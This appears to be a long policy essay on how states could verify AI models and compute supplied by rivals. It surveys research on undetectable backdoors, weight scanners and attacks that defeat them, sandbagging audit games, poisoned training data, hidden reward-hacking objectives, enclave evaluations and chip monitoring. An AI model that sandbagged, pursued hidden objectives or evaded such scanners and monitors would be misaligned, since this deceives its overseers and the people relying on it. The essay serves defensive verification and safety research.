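*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it slightly change any application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it. The bank tests the model on ordinary applications and finds nothing wrong.

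Their most general result applies to any model of this kind when the tester can only send inputs and read the answers. If secure digital signatures exist, which most internet security relies on, a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor that no tester with feasible computing power can detect by finding even one input on which the altered model and the original differ.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved a stronger result for two simple designs, random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer. A trainer can hide a change even from a tester who has the weights and the training data. The trainer follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time. For random Fourier features, the problem is Continuous Learning With Errors, which is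 related to the lattice problems used in modern cryptography. For the single-layer networks, it is sparse PCA, which involves finding a faint pattern in noisy data.

The general result means that a recipient with only hosted access can never prove, by asking questions, that a language model has no backdoor. It does not show that a backdoor would stay hidden from a tester who can examine the weights. The stronger result does show this, but not for the transformers behind today's language models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that later proofs extend the stronger result to some image models, and to a class of deep networks in which even unlimited computing power would not reveal the backdoor. Undetectable backdoors may therefore be possible in large language models too, but this does not mean that a typical backdoor is undetectable.

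How hard a backdoor is to find depends largely on how it was installed. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples, such as which requests get a harmful answer. The backdoor works only if the model learns the rule that decides which inputs trigger it. A defender with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot install the backdoor. Consistent with the theory, no backdoor in Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters both worked well and resisted reconstruction.

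This is more reassuring about outsiders who slip bad data into a training set than about the supplier. A supplier also controls the random numbers and can edit the weights directly, and Kaneko's proof doesn't cover either. The defender also needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, which a recipient usually lacks.

Goldwasser and colleagues discuss ways to neutralise a backdoor without finding it. The recipient could supply the random numbers used in training and require proof that the supplier followed the training procedure. This approach suits cases where the supplier only rents out computing power, but is much harder when the supplier also designs the procedure. The recipient could train the model a little further, although some backdoors survive this. It could also add random noise to every input, but would need to know roughly how large a change to the input the backdoor relies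 on.

### Scanning the weights for a backdoor

Searching for a trigger by trial and error is impractical. One of Khilar's test models had the trigger "Quartz ledger:", which its software splits into four tokens from a vocabulary of 49,152. There are about 5.8 × 10¹⁸ four-token phrases, so trying them all at a million a second would take about 185,000 years.

Scanners narrow the search by looking for side effects of the backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes three. Backdoored models tend to memorise the training examples that planted the backdoor, and can be prompted to reproduce them. When a trigger appears, the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the request, and its answer becomes unusually predictable. Part of the trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. The paper's scanner prompts the model to reproduce memorised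 text, picks out suspicious phrases, and ranks them by how strongly they produce these effects. It needs the model's weights but no prior knowledge of the trigger or what it does.

Microsoft's scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, according to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* (2026). Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5 per cent chance of flagging none of the 13. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, a two-hundredth of Kimi K3's total. Microsoft says the method has more trouble with backdoors that produce varied outputs, such as many different kinds of insecure code, and can miss triggers that a developer added as fingerprints.

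Khilar reads the trigger from the weights without running the model. The method compares a suspect model with the trusted model it was made from, and measures which tokens the changes affect most. Further training always changes some tokens more than others, so Khilar also measures about five harmless variants of the same model to learn what is normal. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked the token "ledger" first. It ranked part of the real trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. But some attacks that Khilar designed against the method defeated it completely, and one did so without weakening the backdoor.

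A state that receives a whole new model from abroad usually has no trusted earlier version to compare it with. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) avoid this problem in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* by making their own reference for comparison.

1. They take a public model that they assume to be clean, which may come from a different family.
2. They train it to imitate the suspect's internal activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These almost certainly do not include the trigger, so the reference learns the suspect's normal behaviour only.
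3. They give both models a larger and more varied set of prompts and rank the prompts by how much the activations differ.
4. An investigator reads the prompts at the top of the list, which often concern subjects close to the trigger even if none contains it.

The researchers tried this with 518 groups of prompts on models with eight different backdoors. They scored each ranking of the groups on a scale where 1 means all the relevant groups came first. Scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.91, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. Backdoors with a fixed trigger phrase had both the lowest score and the two highest. The researchers also tested one strategy that an attacker who knew about the method might use, and it could not suppress the signal without weakening the backdoor.

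These methods give a recipient a good chance of finding a careless or standard backdoor. But a government that builds a backdoor into a model meant for a rival would probably test it against every published scanner first. The results also come from small models. TrojAI, an American research programme on detecting such tampering, concluded that weight analysis "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures", according to Khilar. A clean scan is therefore weak evidence that a model with trillions of parameters is safe.

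### The British exercise on sandbagging

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic tested whether skilled auditors could recognise sandbagging. They held a contest between two teams of three or four people, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). The red team prepared five versions of the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3. Two did worse on certain tests unless the request contained a password, which let the organisers confirm that the ability was still there. The other three kept their full performance but had odd habits that might mislead an auditor, such as using too many double negatives. The blue team had to say which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

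| Stage | Time | Methods allowed | Models classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 160 person-hours | Reading answers, varying the prompts, and reading activations for signs of deception | 1 of 5 |
| Two | 80 person-hours | The same methods, plus further training of the models | 2 of 5 |

In the first stage, the blue team wrongly accused all three honest models of sandbagging and missed one of the sandbaggers. Tossing a coin for each model would have got two or three right on average. The sandbaggers imitated a weaker model so well that their answers revealed little, while the honest models' odd habits made them look suspicious. Activation readings exposed one sandbagger on many tests, but they also raised false alarms, and the team could not tell which readings to trust.

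Training helped more. The blue team restored every sandbagger's full performance by training it on a single correct answer from the test in question. Training on other tests did not work. Some honest models also improved after being given a correct answer, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

A recipient that wants a capable model is better off than the score of two out of five suggests. It can restore a missing ability by training the model on a few good examples of each important task, without settling whether the supplier cheated. To do this, it needs to know which tasks to check and have either the weights or a hosted service that lets customers adapt the model. A recipient that wants to accuse the supplier of breaking an agreement is in a weaker position, because the supplier can say that the extra training taught the model something new.

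The exercise represents a malicious supplier fairly well, because the red team deliberately trained its models to fool evaluators. But it involved one blue team and one base model, and all the tests had clear right answers. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model locked with a password may be easier to restore to full performance than one that underperforms without having been deliberately trained to. An earlier practice round with simpler models went better, although the blue team missed one of the two sandbaggers in 40 person-hours.

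### Training data that looks clean

Seeing the training data as well as the model protects a recipient less than it appears to, as two results from late 2026 show.

In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned, meaning that it acts against its developers' intentions. They told Claude to write such data for a small research model and let Claude test its attempts against the screen until it succeeded. A supplier that knows which screen a recipient uses could do the same, so the recipient should keep the details of its screen secret.

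A month later, *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that poisoned data that is almost harmless alone can create a backdoor when combined with clean data. In one experiment, the poisoned examples were lists of numbers written for a user called Michael by a model instructed to answer in German. A small model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added similar lists written for other users without that instruction, it answered in German to 72 per cent of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of those that didn't, although no training example contained a German word.

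They attribute this to the contrast that the clean lists provide. If every example mentions Michael, the name doesn't help the model predict when the hidden trait appears, but it does once other names appear without the trait. The same effect appeared in a second language model, in a small image classifier, and with harmful traits, though more weakly. In a test involving examples of cheating on tasks, adding clean examples raised the rate of misaligned answers from 6.7 to 15.7 per cent when the model received the instructions that had accompanied the cheating examples in training. The rate did not change under an ordinary prompt.

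Auditors often divide a large dataset into parts and check each separately, or train a small model on a suspicious part and test its behaviour. Clarke and colleagues' results mean that both checks can miss a backdoor. To find one, the auditor would have to train a model on the suspicious part together with similar clean data, then look for behaviour that depends on a feature found only in the suspicious part. This is feasible for a fine-tuning set of a few thousand examples, but a pre-training set of trillions of tokens has so many possible combinations that nobody could try more than a tiny fraction of them.

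### Hidden objectives and the value of deeper access

Training data is very useful to an auditor who wants to know why a model behaves strangely. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit errors in the automated scoring that rewards good answers during training. For example, the model had learned that the scoring favoured recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate where it did not belong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three teams found the objective using the training data, the model's internal activations and carefully chosen prompts. The fourth team could only send requests and read the answers, and it did not find the objective.

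One model and four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate. The training data also included documents that described the scoring errors, so searching it was unusually productive. A supplier hiding an objective would try not to leave such documents behind. Even so, the team with the least access failed, which fits the result of the British exercise, where reading answers was not enough.

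| Auditor's access | What it adds | Evidence | What can still escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted answers | Tests for bias, refusals and common faults | The team with only this access missed the hidden objective | Anything that depends on a rare trigger |
| Hosted service with fine-tuning | Recovery of abilities the model conceals | One correct example restored every sandbagger, though the testers had the weights | Abilities nobody thinks to test |
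| Weights | Scans for triggers and comparisons of activations | Microsoft's scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors with fixed outputs | Backdoors designed to defeat the scan |
| Weights and training data | A search for the cause of odd behaviour | All three teams with both found the hidden objective | Data that looks harmless or acts only in combination |

Hosted access is better suited to finding a broad bias, because such a bias shows up in ordinary answers. A ministry could ask a model to choose between two bids, one from the supplier's country and one from elsewhere, then swap the names and ask again. If the model picks the bid from the supplier's country 53 per cent of the time when the bids are equally good, about 2,200 independent comparisons would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the bias, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, at a small cost. The ministry should use realistic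 requests, since a model that recognises a test may behave differently.

Auditors can also put a model in an invented situation and watch what it does. AISI gave three Anthropic models the role of research assistant in a simulated AI laboratory, where they had opportunities to sabotage the work. Anthropic has published a free tool, Petri, in which AI agents create such situations automatically. These methods need only hosted access and can cover many more situations than human testers could write, but they are unlikely to find a secret phrase by chance.

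### Testing without revealing the model or the questions

A supplier may refuse to hand over weights for a test, and the recipient has reasons to keep its test questions secret. A supplier that knows the questions can train the model to answer them well, and questions also leak into training by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training of about half of 31 models. Some questions are also dangerous in themselves, since a test of what a model knows about biological weapons may contain such knowledge (Harack, *AI Verification*, 2026). *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing arrangements do too little to protect evaluators' secrets.

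One solution is to run the test in a secure enclave, a machine that uses a trusted execution environment to keep both sides' material private. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how the nonprofit OpenMined tried this with AISI and Anthropic in 2024.

1. Each side prepared a mock version of what it wanted to protect. The mock model and mock questions had the same format as the real ones but invented contents.
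2. A researcher used the mocks to write the test program, and listed what it would be allowed to read and to output.
3. Both sides reviewed and signed the program. They could also check the enclave's attestation, to confirm that it was running the agreed software.
4. Each side sent its real material to the enclave over an encrypted connection. The enclave ran the test, gave the results to the researcher and shut down, deleting everything else.

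The whole process took 28 minutes. Moving the files and running the test took little more than one minute, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run. The demonstration showed that two organisations could follow the procedure, but it used only public material. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for AISI's questions, so neither organisation had anything to lose if the procedure failed.

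In 2026, Google let AVERI, an American nonprofit, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a model whose weights Google keeps secret (Isaac, Messing and Lum, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, 2026). AVERI used questions that no model had ever processed, on subjects such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google could see neither the questions nor the answers.

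The protection was incomplete. Google could not rewrite all of its private code for the pilot, so AVERI accepted some code it could not inspect. Google's own services also signed and checked the attestation, on Google's cloud. An enclave protects its users only if the cloud operator and the chipmaker do not conspire against them. An American nonprofit testing an American model may reasonably assume they won't, but a Chinese institute would have to trust an American developer, cloud operator and chipmaker, all of which the US government can give orders to.

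Harack thinks the 2024 demonstration's approach could work at scale today for commercial models, but is not confident it would withstand a determined effort by the United States or China. For the most sensitive tests, he suggests a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. The supplier would commit to its model in advance, and the centre would check that the model it received matched the commitment before running the recipient's tests. Model size is another obstacle. Google's pilot used one H100 chip, whereas Kimi K3 needs about two dozen, and the timing of messages between chips could leak information. The US standards agency NIST has also agreed to work with OpenMined on private evaluation methods.

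Enclaves make published test results easier to trust, because the attestation links each result to specific software and a specific model. They do not stop a supplier from choosing which results to publish. Trask, Messing and colleagues describe a leading laboratory that privately tested 27 versions of a model on a public ranking and published only the best. If 27 equally good models take the same test, luck alone will put the best score about two standard errors above the models' true level. An agreement should therefore require the supplier to state the model's hash before the test begins and to report every attempt.

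### Whether rivals can trust each other's open models

When a model's weights are open, at least the supplier does not need an enclave. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper argue in The Wire China (2026) that this makes open models a good starting point for cooperation between the United States and China. Researchers in either country can download the other's open models and check them against a standard, with "no blind trust or specialized infrastructure". CAISI has already tested open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Loke and Casper suggest a joint technical group that would begin with shared concerns and might later agree on standards for high-risk open models.

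Open weights make checking easier. A Chinese laboratory can run any scan on an American open model, as often as it likes, without telling anyone. The results are not necessarily conclusive, because current scanners have mostly been shown to work on models hundreds of times smaller than the largest open ones, and many open releases leave out the training data. But the recipient can keep testing as methods improve, so a backdoor has to stay hidden through years of future research as well as today's scans. This may be the strongest deterrent to planting one that open weights provide.

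Chinese experts have a different complaint about closed models. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026), Dong Ting of Tsinghua University objects that American institutions write the standards for judging American products, and that outsiders cannot tell how much of the assessment the developer did itself. Dong argues that access to Anthropic's Mythos followed political alliances more closely than safety records. An evaluation system built on closed American models looks to Beijing to be inseparable from the interests of the companies that sell them. Dong also acknowledges that a promise of safety means little to Washington if outsiders cannot verify it.

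The dispute over access in June 2026 supports part of this argument, since the American order excluded people by nationality, but it does not show that the American tests produced wrong results. Dong proposes that scientists from China, the United States and other countries decide together which abilities to test and what evidence to require, with independent checks that continue after release and do not expose the weights. This would meet the objection about who sets the standards, but each side would still need to keep some questions secret, because a supplier that helped write the whole test could prepare its model for it.

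American politicians have similar doubts about Chinese models, even though the weights are public. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a report on American companies that use these models, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the chairmen accept that the models are cheap, easy to customise and good, but they call their growing use a security risk and warn that removing them later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models as an alternative.

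Beijing cannot switch off a model that already runs on an American company's computers, so the risk differs from the one that foreign users of Anthropic faced in June. Chinese developers could stop releasing new models, but hidden behaviour is the greater worry. When Haselhorst and colleagues examined the Chinese model Qwen2.5 for censorship, prompts on sensitive political topics ranked well above chance in one of their two measures, which is some evidence of political bias. Political censorship is much less serious than sabotage, however, and an American company that uses the model to write software may never encounter it.

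A ban in sensitive places is defensible because no available test can rule out a backdoor in a very large model, and a backdoor in a power station's software could do great damage. The same reasoning applies to an American model in an Indian or Brazilian power station. Replacing Chinese models with American ones there would only change which foreign government the operator has to trust. For work whose results people can easily check, such as translating public documents, a scan and a test for bias are probably enough.

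## Checking that nothing has been held back

A recipient can scan, test and re-run a model it has received, but it can only infer what the supplier has withheld. Suppose an agreement covers every model above a certain level of ability and the supplier delivers three. The recipient will not learn whether there is a fourth by examining those three, so it has to investigate the supplier's data centres, chips and staff.

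### Correct and complete declarations

Nuclear inspectors have long faced a similar problem. States without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the IAEA. A declaration is correct if the listed material is where the state says it is and remains in peaceful use. It is complete if the state has no other nuclear material or activities. The IAEA (2013) says it has the right and the obligation to verify that declarations are both correct and complete.

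Nuclear inspectors check whether a state's declaration is correct by visiting known sites, where they can measure the material and read the operator's records. Checking whether the declaration is complete became a priority after the International Atomic Energy Agency uncovered a covert weapons programme in Iraq in 1991. In 1995 the agency's board reaffirmed that inspections should also cover completeness, according to a timeline from the U.S. Department of Energy (2021).

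According to the IAEA, confidence that a declaration is complete comes from being able to detect undeclared activity. Inspectors compare the declaration with other information, look for inconsistencies and ask to visit undeclared places. Many states have signed an additional protocol that gives inspectors more information and access to more locations. Inspectors found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared places in Iran that they visited in 2019 and 2020. In 2025 the IAEA was still asking Iran to explain the particles.

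Checking that a state has held nothing back depends heavily on how far it cooperates. South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons, joined the NPT in 1991 and then helped inspectors through a long and difficult check that eventually succeeded. North Korea cooperated at first but much less once problems emerged, and the agency could not determine whether its initial report was complete.

Even with an additional protocol, it takes years to establish that a state has declared everything. For 2024, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities in 75 of the 137 states that had both a full safeguards agreement and an additional protocol. For 61 others, it could conclude this only about the declared material. Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024* (2024) explains that the stronger conclusion means the agency found no indication of undeclared material or activities.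 This does not prove that there were none.

Some governments have also challenged the IAEA's authority to look for undeclared material at all, according to the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*. An AI agreement should therefore state explicitly that inspectors may search for undeclared work.

AI inspectors would have a harder job in one respect. Uranium particles can stay at a site for years, whereas a supplier can copy a model onto a few hard drives and wipe the machines that trained it. Chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium. They are physical and expensive, and according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a single manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones. Most designs for verifying completeness therefore start by establishing what the chips have been used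 for.

### Compute accounting

Training a powerful model takes an enormous number of operations, so a supplier that secretly trained one must have used chips it said were doing something else. Compute accounting compares the work a supplier's chips could have done with the work the supplier declares.

Suppose a supplier has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and they run for 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation:

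100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × (90 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations

The declared work has to account for that total. Engineers estimate that training a model takes six operations per active parameter for each training token. Using the finished model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. The supplier's accounts for the 90 days might look like this.

| Declared work | Operations |
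|---|---|
| Training a model with 1 trillion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens | 1.8 × 10²⁶ |
| Serving 30 trillion tokens with a model of the same size | 0.6 × 10²⁶ |
| Smaller experiments | 0.4 × 10²⁶ |
| Unexplained | 0.3 × 10²⁶ |

The unexplained computation is about three-quarters of what Meta used to train Llama 3, so the verifier would want to know what it was used for. But if the chips ran at 36 per cent utilisation instead of 40, they did only 2.8 × 10²⁶ operations, and none of them are unexplained. An error of four percentage points in estimating utilisation is therefore enough to hide the training of a large model or to lead the verifier to accuse an honest supplier.

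The calculation assumes the verifier has counted every chip and knows how fast each one could run. Many chips work about twice as fast at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit, so the supplier has to declare the precision too. The verifier also needs a good estimate of utilisation, which is usually lower when a model is answering users than when it is being trained.

Finally, the calculation assumes that the declared runs were as big as the supplier says. If the training run in the table really used only 20 trillion tokens, the supplier has 0.6 × 10²⁶ unrecorded operations left for something else. An honest supplier's accounts can also be confusing, because training software sometimes repeats calculations to save memory, which takes more operations than the formula predicts.

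### Random checks

The verifier can test whether the declared work is genuine by dividing the records into segments, picking some at random and having the work in those segments repeated. As with sampling a hosted model's answers, if a share p of the segments is false and the verifier checks n of them, the chance of catching at least one false segment is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Segments checked | Chance of catching a false one if 1% are false | Chance if 0.1% are false |
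|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Almost certain | 95% |

The number of samples needed depends on how small a violation matters, as a share of the total work, and not on the size of the data centre. One per cent of the work in the example is 3.1 × 10²⁴ operations, three times the size above which Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would ban a training run. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching a hidden run of 10²⁴ operations, the verifier needs about 930 samples if every segment contains the same amount of work.

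The formula assumes that the verifier chooses segments independently and at random, after the supplier has committed to its records. Three hundred segments from the same afternoon would show little about the other 89 days. The formula also assumes that checking a false segment always reveals that it is false. If checks reveal only half of the false segments examined, the chance of finding at least one with 300 samples falls from 95 to 78 per cent. Exact replay makes such misses less likely, but it depends on controlling the rounding differences between chips.

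Sampling can test only work that appears in the records. Accounting limits how much work a known site can leave out of them, so a verifier needs both. Neither method covers a data centre that the verifier does not know about.

### Six layers of evidence

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say the verifier has to confirm that the declared uses of compute are what the supplier says they are, that nothing else is running in known data centres, and that there are no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. They propose six sources of evidence, which they call layers.

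| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Features built into the chips | Each chip logs its own activity for confidential analysis | The chip's supplier may be untrustworthy, and owners may have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data that chips exchange, and software looks for conflicts with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
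| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments help estimate the total compute, and secure chips repeat parts of the declared work | The analysis probably needs a separate trusted cluster |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Success depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
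| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted communications | Other countries cannot easily check the evidence |

Verifiers can use power meters to check a site's accounts of its computing use against physical measurements. A chip generally draws more power when it is working hard, so a verifier should question a site that declares light use while drawing nearly its full power. To calculate the number of operations from the readings, the verifier has to model how much power each kind of work should need, and Baker and colleagues list that modelling as an unsolved research problem.

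They argue that each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance by itself, and that together the layers would compensate for each other's faults. If all six were independent and each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, one violation in 64 would escape them all. That estimate is too optimistic, because a government that staffs a secret project with its most loyal people weakens three layers at once: whistleblowing, interviews and the recruitment of informants. If those three fail together, one violation in eight would escape the other three.

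Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical difficulty they identified. But they expect that, without much more research, states could get round the chip features, taps and sensors. Their proposals cover only work that uses thousands of chips for several months. This keeps inspectors out of universities and small companies, but a supplier could withhold the results of smaller projects with little risk of detection.

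### Simple monitors and a shared data centre

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately choose assumptions that make verification hard: developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, algorithms may improve fast, armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and a treaty may have to cover that work too. Under those conditions, a verifier cannot concentrate on a few huge sites or ask to read everything.

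Their scheme combines narrow-purpose monitoring hardware with a data centre that both sides have verified. A device that does one job, such as recording traffic, is easier to inspect than a general-purpose computer. The process could run as follows.

1. Both sides examine the monitoring devices, which technicians then install in the supplier's data centres.
2. The supplier passes the records, in encrypted form, to the jointly verified data centre.
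3. A program that both sides have approved compares the records with the rules.
4. The program releases its finding but not the records.

The arrangement resembles the enclaves evaluators use to test private models, but both sides check the building and machines instead of relying on a chipmaker or a cloud company. The UN board also suggests neutral data centres that the parties build and guard together.

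Harack and colleagues rate rules for data centres as unverifiable today, but think that states could verify them "within a few years" if they made a serious effort. They consider the sharing of knowledge or chips verifiable now, as long as the supplier can tolerate the risk of misuse. That is reasonable if a treaty lists particular documents or numbers of chips. But if the treaty promises everything of a certain kind, the recipient needs to know what happens in the supplier's data centres, so it has to wait for the technology that would verify rules for data centres.

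### The Glass Perimeter

A shared data centre needs machines that both sides trust, and rivals may never agree on a chip. Cankaya's working paper *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a design that doesn't require them to agree on one. Nuclear arms control researchers spent about three decades trying to build electronics that both superpowers could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. Cankaya's design therefore lets each side use its own computers and connects them with parts that contain no electronics. It is nicknamed "Glass Perimeter", after the optical fibre at the boundary.

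1. Every permitted connection between a group of AI servers and the outside world runs through optical fibre. A passive splitter divides the light, so that an identical copy of the traffic reaches a device that the verifier has built.
2. The verifier's device computes hashes of the traffic and may send out nothing else. Another splitter shows the supplier what the device is sending, and the supplier computes the same hashes to make sure they contain no stolen data.
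3. The supplier keeps the original traffic and a list of the jobs it belongs to.
4. The verifier later picks some hashes at random. The supplier takes the matching data into a sealed room on its own site, where each side's computers repeat the work and check it against the rules.
5. Only a short verdict leaves the room, again through a connection that both sides can watch.

The hashes prevent the supplier from changing its account later. The verifier can also recheck old records with better software, so any deception has to escape detection by future methods as well as current ones.

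A supplier could also smuggle information past a tap by encoding it in the timing of its data packets or in unused parts of their headers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that removes such signals. Where the gateway needs random numbers, both sides contribute to them through a digital version of a coin toss, so neither can control the result. Radio signals and power lines could also carry hidden messages, and these need separate safeguards.

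The design suits a model that is answering requests, because a few hundred chips can do that work as a separate unit and the traffic in and out is modest. It is harder to apply to training, where the chips exchange far more data, so the perimeter may have to enclose the whole cluster, or the taps must handle much faster connections. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya leaves open whether the light would need amplifying after each split.

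A mismatch would not prove that the supplier had cheated, because a stray particle can flip a bit in memory and checking software can misjudge an unusual case. The agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every fault as a violation, but accepting every excuse would make cheating easy. Cankaya wants the two sides to measure the normal rate of faults during trials and agree on stages for investigating anything unusual. The design also does not look for data centres outside the perimeter.

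### Inspected sites and the missing 1.5 per cent

The AI Futures Project tries to account for nearly every chip. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to *AI 2040*, explains how the United States and China would do it.

1. Chip designers and factories send new chips only to licensed customers, and auditors from both countries check the deliveries.
2. The governments locate existing chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and sales records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC help to trace the rest.
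3. The owners move the chips to licensed data centres, called "whitesites", which the other country's auditors may inspect.
4. The auditors confirm that monitoring equipment is in place and that nobody has tampered with it.

The group estimates that this would account for 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The figure looks high for China, where many chips arrived through smugglers whose customers do not appear in Nvidia's records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 chips by the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, about a third of all the computing power in China.

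On those figures, China had the equivalent of about 2 million H100s, and 1.5 per cent of that is 30,000. Even if inspectors found every legally acquired chip, they would have to find more than 95 per cent of the smuggled ones to reach the group's estimate. They might do so if Beijing cooperated, but a government that wanted to keep a secret reserve would probably build it from the chips with the poorest records.

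At 40 per cent utilisation, a reserve of 30,000 H100s could perform about 9 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, more than twice the amount used to train Llama 3. The AI Futures Project mainly considers whether a secret project could overtake the open one, and calculates that this would take more than a decade. *Additional Research for Plan A* calls the group's modelling of covert projects its best guess and acknowledges that members had different intuitions. A secret project would go faster if it started from a strong model, and *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* warns that leaked weights would greatly accelerate it. A hidden site is a problem for a recipient with a right to every model long before the secret project could threaten to overtake the open one.

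### What exists and what is still on paper

In July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (2026), by the engineering firm Amodo, describes two projects that could contribute to such tools. Amodo is building a pilot that taps the traffic of a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and repeats some of the rack's work. Lucid Computing, a startup, has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers, and a government-funded team is trying to defeat the equipment. That team controls the test plan and publishes the failures too, which should make the results more useful than a company's own demonstration.

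A simpler approach is to limit how much data groups of chips can exchange, since training needs far more communication than answering requests. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* supports this idea with experiments on AI chips. It also mentions physical network taps that Amodo and another group, Ulyssean, have prototyped.

| Component | State in late 2026 | How long the rest may take |
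|---|---|---|
| Chip counts, interviews and whistleblower programmes | Usable once governments agree on access | Relatively little preparation |
| Optical splitters and traffic recorders | In commercial use, for example at stock exchanges | Basic parts are ready |
| Secure taps for AI clusters | Prototypes from Ulyssean and Amodo | A few months for a small team to build a demonstration device, according to Cankaya and colleagues |
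| Limits on communication between chips | A prototype from Amodo and experiments by MIRI | No firm date |
| Monitoring for whole data centres | Pilots on a few racks | One to two years in *Introducing Plan A*; a few years according to Harack and colleagues |
| Jointly verified data centre | A proposal | Part of the same few years |
| Chip-based verification that rival states can rely on | Commercial chips have some of the security features | Between two years and never, according to experts the UN board cites |

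The shorter estimates are generally for a working device, and the longer ones are for equipment that could withstand a hostile government. Cankaya wants a retrofit to cost less than a tenth as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than a hundredth.

A shortage of people could cause more delay than the engineering. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya reports on the first workshop of its kind, where about 40 participants mostly agreed on what to build first but found the field short of talent and money. They also judged that China had essentially no community working on AI treaty verification. Beijing is unlikely to allow American monitoring devices into its data centres until its own experts have spent a long time trying to break them.

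### What compute records do not show

Even perfect records of a supplier's chips would leave out much of what the supplier knows. Remembering a better training method uses no computing power, so the records would not show it. If the agreement covers algorithmic knowledge, the supplier can hand over older methods and withhold newer ones that its researchers have not written down.

Small experiments are almost as easy to hide. An experiment that takes 10²² operations is about 0.003 per cent of the work in the 100,000-chip example, so the verifier would need roughly 93,000 random samples to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it. The supplier could also run it on a few chips in an office, and Xin's optimizer tests needed only one chip.

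Methods that matter most at large scale are harder for the supplier to hide, because developers have to test them on bigger models and those tests appear in the compute records. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that most past progress came from methods that depend on scale, these records would lead a verifier to many of the valuable secrets. But an entry such as "architecture experiments, 2 × 10²⁵ operations" shows how much computing the supplier used, not what it learned. To find that out, the verifier would have to examine the code and results in the sealed room.

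The UN board points out that developers can rent data centres in other countries, so undeclared sites may also be abroad. The recipient's inspectors would then need permission from a government that may not have signed the agreement.

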